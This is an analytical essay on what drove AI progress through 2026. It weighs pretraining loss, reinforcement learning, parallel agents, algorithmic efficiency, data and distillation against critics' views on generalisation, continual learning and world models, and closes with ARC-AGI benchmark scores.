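Pretraining may still have contributed to those gains, because a large pretrained model can be used to improve a smaller one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Anthropic successfully trained Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model it had announced but never released, then used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's outputs. If that is right, some of Sonnet's ability came from a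 bigger pretraining run that Sonnet's own loss doesn't reflect.

In Anthropic's more recent figures, lower loss closely tracks higher capability. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225, and AECI rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Only one pair of models breaks the pattern. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an internal model from August scored 175.8 despite its lower loss of 0.238. But Anthropic was presumably also improving its RL over those months, so the pattern can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

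### GPT-4.5 as a test of pretraining

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of pretraining alone. OpenAI made it by pretraining a larger model, without the RL on long reasoning that produced o1 and o3. Understanding AI describes press reports from late 2024 that all three leading laboratories were disappointed with recent large training runs, and that OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

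The fairest comparison for GPT-4.5 is GPT-4o, which also lacked long reasoning. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its AECI was 10 points higher, so better pretraining produced a more capable model. GPT-4.5 looked like a failure because o3 arrived within two months and scored another 12 points higher, though its loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. There is no published score for a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's RL, which would show whether the two gains add up.

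Transformer's explanation for the pause in pretraining fits this reading. Earlier GPT releases had led people to expect another hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, but that would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Meanwhile, researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Scaling up pretraining still worked in 2025, but RL was a better use of the money.

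### The fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's figures also contain the best evidence that pretraining is contributing again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, excluding one unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

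The exact multiple is uncertain. 机器之心 reports that METR puts it at about 4 to 10 times and found no acceleration of similar size in ECI, which means that a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in capability. The table shows the same mismatch. Over the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose at about 24 points a year while the loss hardly changed. Over the next 19 months, to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and AECI rose at only about 17 points a year. Perhaps better pretraining was making up for slowing gains from RL. Two pairs of models are too few to tell, and a point near the top of the index may be harder to gain than one lower down.

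The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have given more weight to the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed its problems, and then applied all the research it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Pachocki's explanation is compatible with gw's. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI doing the work.

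The loss figures support gw. Loss barely fell between GPT-4 in March 2023, at about 0.91, and o3 two years later, at 0.902. METR's slope of 0.022 a year for the earlier period averages this near-standstill with the much larger fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The shape of Anthropic's curve is a useful check. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. Its best internal model from November had a loss of 0.225, which gives a rate of about 0.043 a year since April, though this mixes release dates with internal ones. That is only about double the earlier rate, far less than seven times. If some general change had made pretraining much easier to improve in early 2026, the decline in Anthropic's loss should have sped up more. A backlog at OpenAI seems the better explanation for most of the difference.

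The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be an artefact of measurement, a concern raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. All the models were tested on the same held-out code, but newer ones could have an unfair advantage if their training data included more code like it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have shifted the earlier points. Measuring losses on several kinds of text, per character instead of per token, would help to settle this. The whole fall in loss is unlikely to be an artefact, because OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics during the same months.

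The next models should show which interpretation is right. OpenAI's unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under three months at the rate METR measured after February, but would take about a year and a half at the earlier rate.

### Returns to more RL

Pretraining has had a scaling law since 2020, but RL had nothing comparable until *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute increases, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off. Some design choices raise the ceiling, while many others only change how fast the model approaches it. With a stable method, Khatri and colleagues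 could predict the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part.

A ceiling like this applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. Any success rate has to level off at or below 100%, and a harder set of problems would have its own curve. The result is a problem for a laboratory that hopes to keep improving one model on the same tasks, but it doesn't limit RL in general.

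Ord's estimate in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) is more discouraging. Using charts that OpenAI and others had published for reasoning models, Ord concluded that RL compute must increase about 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in run-time compute. RL may still be worthwhile because it improves a model once for all its users, while run-time compute is needed for every answer. The returns from RL are poor partly because an attempt thousands of tokens long may yield only a single 1 or 0 as feedback, whereas pretraining gives the algorithm a correct answer for every token.

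Poor returns didn't matter much while RL was a small part of the budget. Raising RL compute from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount increases it a hundredfold while less than doubling total compute, but a laboratory can do this only once. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (2025) argued that RL compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. The comment concerned METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete. It estimated that if the boost from RL ended there, it would have moved the long-term trend in this measure forward by less than a year.

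*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* adds that RL on a fixed pretrained model may have diminishing returns, and that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model than its predecessors. This worry was reasonable in 2025, but by late 2026 both companies had much better pretrained models to apply RL to, even though, according to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP.

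### Returns to parallel agents and the Navier–Stokes run

Adding agents is the simplest way to use more run-time compute, but the returns may be even worse. The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that more agents get through a list of separate problems faster but help much less with solving harder problems.

The gain from adding agents depends on how quickly returns diminish. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows as their number to the power 0.1. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same amount of output as the last, or less. By contrast, Eth and Davidson assume in an illustrative model of self-improvement that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers.

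Naam admits there is less experimental data than he would like. Teams of agents are also new, and better ways of organising them could change the returns. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, found it persuasive but wasn't sure how much it mattered while the underlying models kept improving so quickly.

A counterexample came in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents worked concurrently for 88 hours, which is equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof. This kind of automatic checking makes a search by thousands of agents practical,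 because nobody has to read the failed attempts.

The run shows that a large team of agents can solve a famous research problem in days, but not how much the last 9,000 agents added. As Naam says, the number of agents measures what OpenAI put in.

It is also unclear how much of the central idea came from the agents. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out an approach that people had already found, which would fit Naam's view that large teams are better at searching than at conceptual breakthroughs.

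Pachocki's account suggests that the model mattered more than the number of agents. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That would make pretraining an important part of the success. But Pachocki doesn't say whether OpenAI also gave the newer model more RL, more time or more agents. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to test the same model with 100 agents, or an older model with all 10,000.

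## How much of the progress came from better algorithms

A newer model has usually had both more compute and better methods than an older one, so a higher score doesn't show which of the two helped. Researchers separate them with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is relative to an older set of methods. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed to reach the same score, their efficiency is 3, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP matches a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with last year's methods. Better training data counts as an improvement in methods here, which matters a great deal.

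### Estimating efficiency from matching scores

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early measurement using image recognition. They measured how much compute later methods needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient.

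Language models are harder to compare, because researchers mostly have to use the models companies release, and companies often keep their training compute secret. The simplest approach is to pick a score and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example of how this can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would make training about 244 million times more efficient in a year, so the gap more likely reflects differences between the two companies.

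Fitting a statistical model to many systems at once gives a less fragile estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this and found that efficiency had risen about threefold a year. It also concluded that growth in compute had probably contributed more to recent gains than better algorithms had.

### The sixfold estimate

The newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the method behind the ECI. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken the same tests, so they estimated a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using

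$\text{score}=\sigma(\alpha(C-D))$

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On the resulting scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute F:

$C=k\ln F+b$

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in methods or data. Three such families had enough results: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting one year's improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

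The result depends heavily on k. With the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20, the gain is about fourfold a year, and with the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12 it is about twentyfold. A lower k means compute adds less capability, so better methods have to explain more of the progress. After allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues could only narrow the gain to between 1 and 50 times a year, where 1 means no algorithmic progress.

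RL and run-time compute also make it harder to measure algorithmic progress. On this scale, the strongest setting of o1 is 0.51 above GPT-4o, although the two have almost the same pretraining loss. By the formula, that gap is equivalent to using 21 times as much training compute. Part of the gap came from RL and run-time compute, but companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, and the formula leaves out run-time compute, so gains from either can be mistaken for better algorithms.

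### Dividing the growth

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and training compute 4.5-fold. Effective compute then grows 27-fold. Since the two rates multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms:

$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 6+\ln 4.5}=\frac{1.79}{1.79+1.50}\approx 54\%$

The capability scale gives the same share. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and 0.297 of that came from better methods.

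The growth rate of compute makes little difference to this estimate. Better algorithms account for 53% of the progress if compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, and 56% if it grows 4.1-fold, the rate for notable AI models of all kinds. The estimate of algorithmic progress matters much more. The *least understood driver* essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including RL, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

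| Source of the estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithms' share if compute grows 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues, using LLaMA 2 | 4× | 48% |
| Ho and colleagues, average | 6× | 54% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 60% |
| Ho and colleagues, using LLaMA 3.1 | 20× | 67% |

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. That is in line with the higher estimates in the table, though none of these estimates is precise enough to rule out an even split.

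### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had usually overestimated their compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that Anthropic later confirmed the figure includes RL. In a reply, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

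Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A year later, a Claude model advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth as much. This again compares two companies, so the difference doesn't measure a year's progress. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

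METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed avoids this problem because it compares one company with itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

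If training compute grows more slowly than 4.5-fold, the share of progress due to algorithms rises. With a sixfold gain from algorithms and only a doubling of compute, it would be 72%. If compute stayed flat, it would be 100%. Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated is therefore plausible for Anthropic even if the industry-wide share is closer to half. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a simple split between compute and algorithms does not account for the compute used to find the algorithms.

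### Methods that pay off only at scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better method helps equally in small and large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which it doesn't. Mixture of experts is a design that uses only some of a network's weights for each token. Suppose it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. In units of 10^20 FLOP spent with the old method, effective compute is then:

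| | Run of 10^20 FLOP | Run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 100,000 |
| New method | 1.1 | 400,000 |

A laboratory that adopts the method and then scales up will see a 10% gain from the method and credit the rest to compute. If it scales up first, it will see a fourfold gain from the method. The final model is the same either way, but the method's share of the total growth, in logarithmic terms, is under 1% in the first case and 11% in the second. Much of the gain comes from combining the method with scale, and there is no correct way to divide that gain between the two.

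In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. They found evidence that the transformer's compute advantage is larger when the target loss is harder to reach. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

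Most other improvements were small. When Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a transformer, such as better ways of tracking word order, each removal typically changed efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the effect hardly varied with scale. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs, together made training 7.9 times as efficient at small scale, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

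Extending these curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer and the switch to the balance of model size and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer. On the newer account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from a few, whose benefits grew as laboratories used them in larger runs.

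The measured rate of progress can depend on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains ever-larger transformers with mixture of experts, a method that Gundlach and colleagues take to be twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale. The laboratory's efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stay constant relative to ordinary transformers.

The figure of 3,360 is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the curves by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change the figure a lot.

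Scale dependence also distorts comparisons less over short periods. Davidson imagines a laboratory that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the laboratory could train a model with the new methods on the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is still 2.5-fold. These numbers are invented too, but the reasoning seems right, because compute grows only a few-fold in a year, whereas it grew enormously between the LSTM era and 2023. Scale dependence is therefore a serious objection to estimates that cover a decade, but a weaker one to Kaplan's claim about recent years.

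### The compute needed to find better methods

Discovering a method that helps only at scale takes a lot of compute. In Davidson's example, a trial at 10^20 FLOP shows a 10% gain, which researchers could easily mistake for noise. If the gain grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, a trial at 10^23 FLOP would show a clear 2.4-fold gain. But testing twenty ideas at that size would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the compute for the final run, and most of the ideas would probably fail. Small trials can also make a method look better than it is. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

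Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from Greenblatt for this relationship:

$\text{rate of software progress}\propto \text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{research compute}^{0.45}$

Under the assumed exponents, the same researchers with four times as much compute for experiments would make software progress 4^0.45, or about 1.9, times as fast. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that spending on compute grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, though this includes the compute used to serve customers. If research compute grew at a similar rate, Anthropic could have found better methods much faster without training a larger model or hiring anyone, and the standard calculation would attribute the whole improvement to algorithms.

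### Better data and distillation

If methods became ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The two networks don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the difference lies mainly in the training data. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages with little filtering. Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba, was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions made to improve its benchmark scores. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

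Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training text with those from better training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training method and a public collection of text, then trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the 2019 methods to the 2025 methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

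The gains from data and methods overlapped here too. Changing both improved efficiency by about 57% a year, or roughly 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains. Data therefore accounts for about 92% of the logarithmic gain if it changes first and about 52% if the methods change first. Both shares are above half, which is decent support for Millidge at this scale.

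It's less clear that the result holds for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on junk, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many new methods were also valuable because they stopped large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested came from the same stock of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed stock only to a limited extent. They did not test synthetic data, which might extend that stock.

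Gundlach and colleagues compared methods by their loss on text and ran no experiments on data, so their work can't settle whether the progress came from better data or from methods that need larger runs. Neither explanation seems sufficient by itself. But Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and better data explains this more easily than such methods do.

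Distillation complicates the accounting further, because a small model that learns from a large one benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP could produce a student for 3 × 10^24, but this apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency is available only to someone who already has the teacher. If some of the Claude models under 10^26 FLOP learned from larger ones, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet reportedly did, their own totals understate the compute needed to produce them.

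Distillation can't explain all of the progress, since Ho and colleagues still found rapid progress after excluding models known to be distilled. Distillation probably matters more for laboratories that are catching up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Following includes both distillation and copying methods that American laboratories have already paid to test.

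### What is left of the claim for compute

Recent progress hasn't come from "compute alone", in the sense of ever-larger training runs with unchanged methods. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, three years of progress reduce the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 216. Matching a 2026 run of 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods would then take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, over 40 times as much as Grok 4 used. At the older estimate of threefold a year, it would still take about five times as much as Grok 4 used.

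The scaling claim is stronger if it counts all of a laboratory's compute. You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Experiments, teacher models and synthetic data all use compute, so a laboratory with little compute would find fewer of the improvements that count as algorithmic. A laboratory also needs people or AI systems to think of ideas worth testing. The evidence therefore fits a version of the scaling claim that includes both compute and algorithms, in which limiting the size of training runs would slow progress but not stop it.

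## The argument that language models lack abilities scale cannot supply

Most of the algorithmic progress measured so far has reduced the compute needed to train much the same kind of model. Some prominent researchers argue that this will never be enough, because people have abilities that language models cannot gain from more compute or from a harness. If they are right, neither scaling nor application engineering will lead to transformative AI until somebody finds new ways for machines to learn.

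Shortly before leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, thinks OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years because language models drew money away from other approaches. Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope less well with situations unlike those in their training.

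### Learning from little experience

In his talks, LeCun compares a large model's training text with what a child has seen by the age of four. The model reads about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 9 × 10^13 bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Its optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying perhaps one byte a second, so the child has taken in

$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2{,}000{,}000\approx 1.2\times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$

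The two amounts are about equal, although a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the text. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information about the world, and that machines should also learn from video and other sensory data.

In raw bytes, the child has received slightly more data than the model, so these numbers don't show that children need less. Children are far more efficient with language, since a four-year-old has heard perhaps 30 million words, about a millionth of what the model has read. Bytes are also a poor measure of information, because most of what reaches the eye in one second is the same as in the second before. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data, so it can't be essential for those abilities.

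Driving is a better example. The Transformer article reports that its author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about driving but still can't drive. Waymo's self-driving cars can, but they have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. If the author averaged 30 miles an hour while learning, Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads.

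That ratio exaggerates the difference, because Waymo's total includes every paid trip its cars have made since they became good enough to carry passengers. The human learner also started with at least fifteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Those years correspond to pretraining, and the 50 hours to brief fine-tuning. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher quoted by Transformer, suggests that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in a human world.

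A system that learns inefficiently can still be useful if developers can copy what it learns. Each human driver has to learn separately, whereas Waymo can put the same trained system in every car. Inefficient learning is a more serious handicap in work where there is little data, such as running a particular company.

### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a 2025 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel made a well-known case that models can't learn such work. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A model also improves as it is corrected during a session, but it loses what it has learned when the session ends.

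Users can write more detailed instructions for the next session. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. Automatic summaries have the same weakness. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that Patel had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

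This argument also counts against the application route. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected much more data on office tasks. Models would do many parts of a job fairly well, but companies would still need people who could build up knowledge of the work.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that people and models differ in degree. In his view, people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, which is similar to RL. He said models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve Patel's transcript problem, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

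Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation in a lifetime. Chinchilla's training used about twice that in 2022, and the largest runs since have used over a thousand times that. This partly supports the critics, because it suggests that models need a better way of learning. But Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people, by practising on huge numbers of artificial tasks and sharing the results among all copies. If so, the first stages of a self-improvement loop would not require AI to learn as efficiently as humans.

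Patel doubts that practice in advance can replace learning on the job. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that laboratories pay for RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that either models will soon learn such things for themselves, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI isn't close. But the training could be worthwhile even if each copy of a model could learn Excel alone, because a laboratory has to teach Excel only once for every copy to know it.

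In the same essay, Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that made real progress on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. He thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

The clearest gains by late 2026 were in memory within a task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come with no instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing only the harness around GPT-5.6 Sol, so that it kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long histories to make them fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect for a stronger model. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the harness preserved its reasoning. The second test was also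 about a third cheaper, because the model could reuse earlier work.

These results undermine the claim that models can't build on experience at all. They don't answer Patel's main complaint, because an editor has to remember months of preferences, and podcast listeners give much less feedback than a puzzle game. Further training could fill part of this gap. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that continual learning would probably begin with weekly, then daily, fine-tuning on data from the job. That would be clumsier than human learning, but a company might not care if the model got better at the work.

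### Models of the physical world

LeCun also objects that planning requires a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of an action. A program that predicts text might learn only which words tend to follow which. Researchers have tested this possibility with small, artificial worlds.

In 2022, a team trained an early GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. The team could read off which discs were on which squares from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip a disc, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. So the model had formed a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves, even though its training data contained only text.

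In a later experiment, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York until the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But the map implied by the predictions contained impossible streets and nonsensical connections. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, because the models often failed to route around the closures.

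Together, the experiments show that learning to predict sequences can produce a usable world model but doesn't guarantee one, and that a system can score well on familiar cases without one. The training data caused part of the problem in New York. Models trained on random routes, which include more unusual turns than sensible routes do, learned better maps. This suggests that more varied data would help, a remedy that supporters of scaling can accept.

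LeCun prefers a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA instead compresses a scene into an abstract description and predicts how the description will change. In a version for robots, training reduces the error

$\lVert g(f(x),a)-f(y)\rVert^2$

where x is what the camera sees now, a is the robot's action and y is what the camera sees afterwards. The network f turns a scene into a description, and g predicts the next description. Since nothing requires f to record the leaves, it can ignore them and keep what matters for the action. (It could also reduce the error to zero by describing every scene identically, so designers need a safeguard against this.) To plan, the robot tries out possible actions in g and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

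A robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. The system had learned something general about objects, but Transformer reports that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to extend it, eventually to abstract problems such as launching a product in a new market.

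Other world models are also at an early stage. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic interactive scenes, but an agent can stay in one for only a few minutes and do little besides walk and jump. The head of Odyssey, a company that makes such models, compares them to GPT-2. World models will need far more data to improve. First-person video of ordinary activities is harder to find than text, so start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. World models, the alternative to scaling language models, may therefore also need a lot of scaling.

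General models have begun to control robots. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Robots under its control solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. These results count against the idea that a language model can't learn to act in the physical world. They are weaker evidence that it could run a robot in a kitchen or on a building site for hours without breaking anything.

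### Puzzles that a model has not seen before

Chollet objects that models do well on tasks like those in their training data and badly on new ones. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike the usual definition, this one concerns learning new work rather than doing existing work, so a system that could already do every job but learned slowly would not meet it.

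In the first two ARC-AGI tests, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as by making objects fall or deleting everything except the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. Up to ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, so a typical person might score well below 100% on that test. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

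| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | Small specialised model | About 76% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private tasks | Winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
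| ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |

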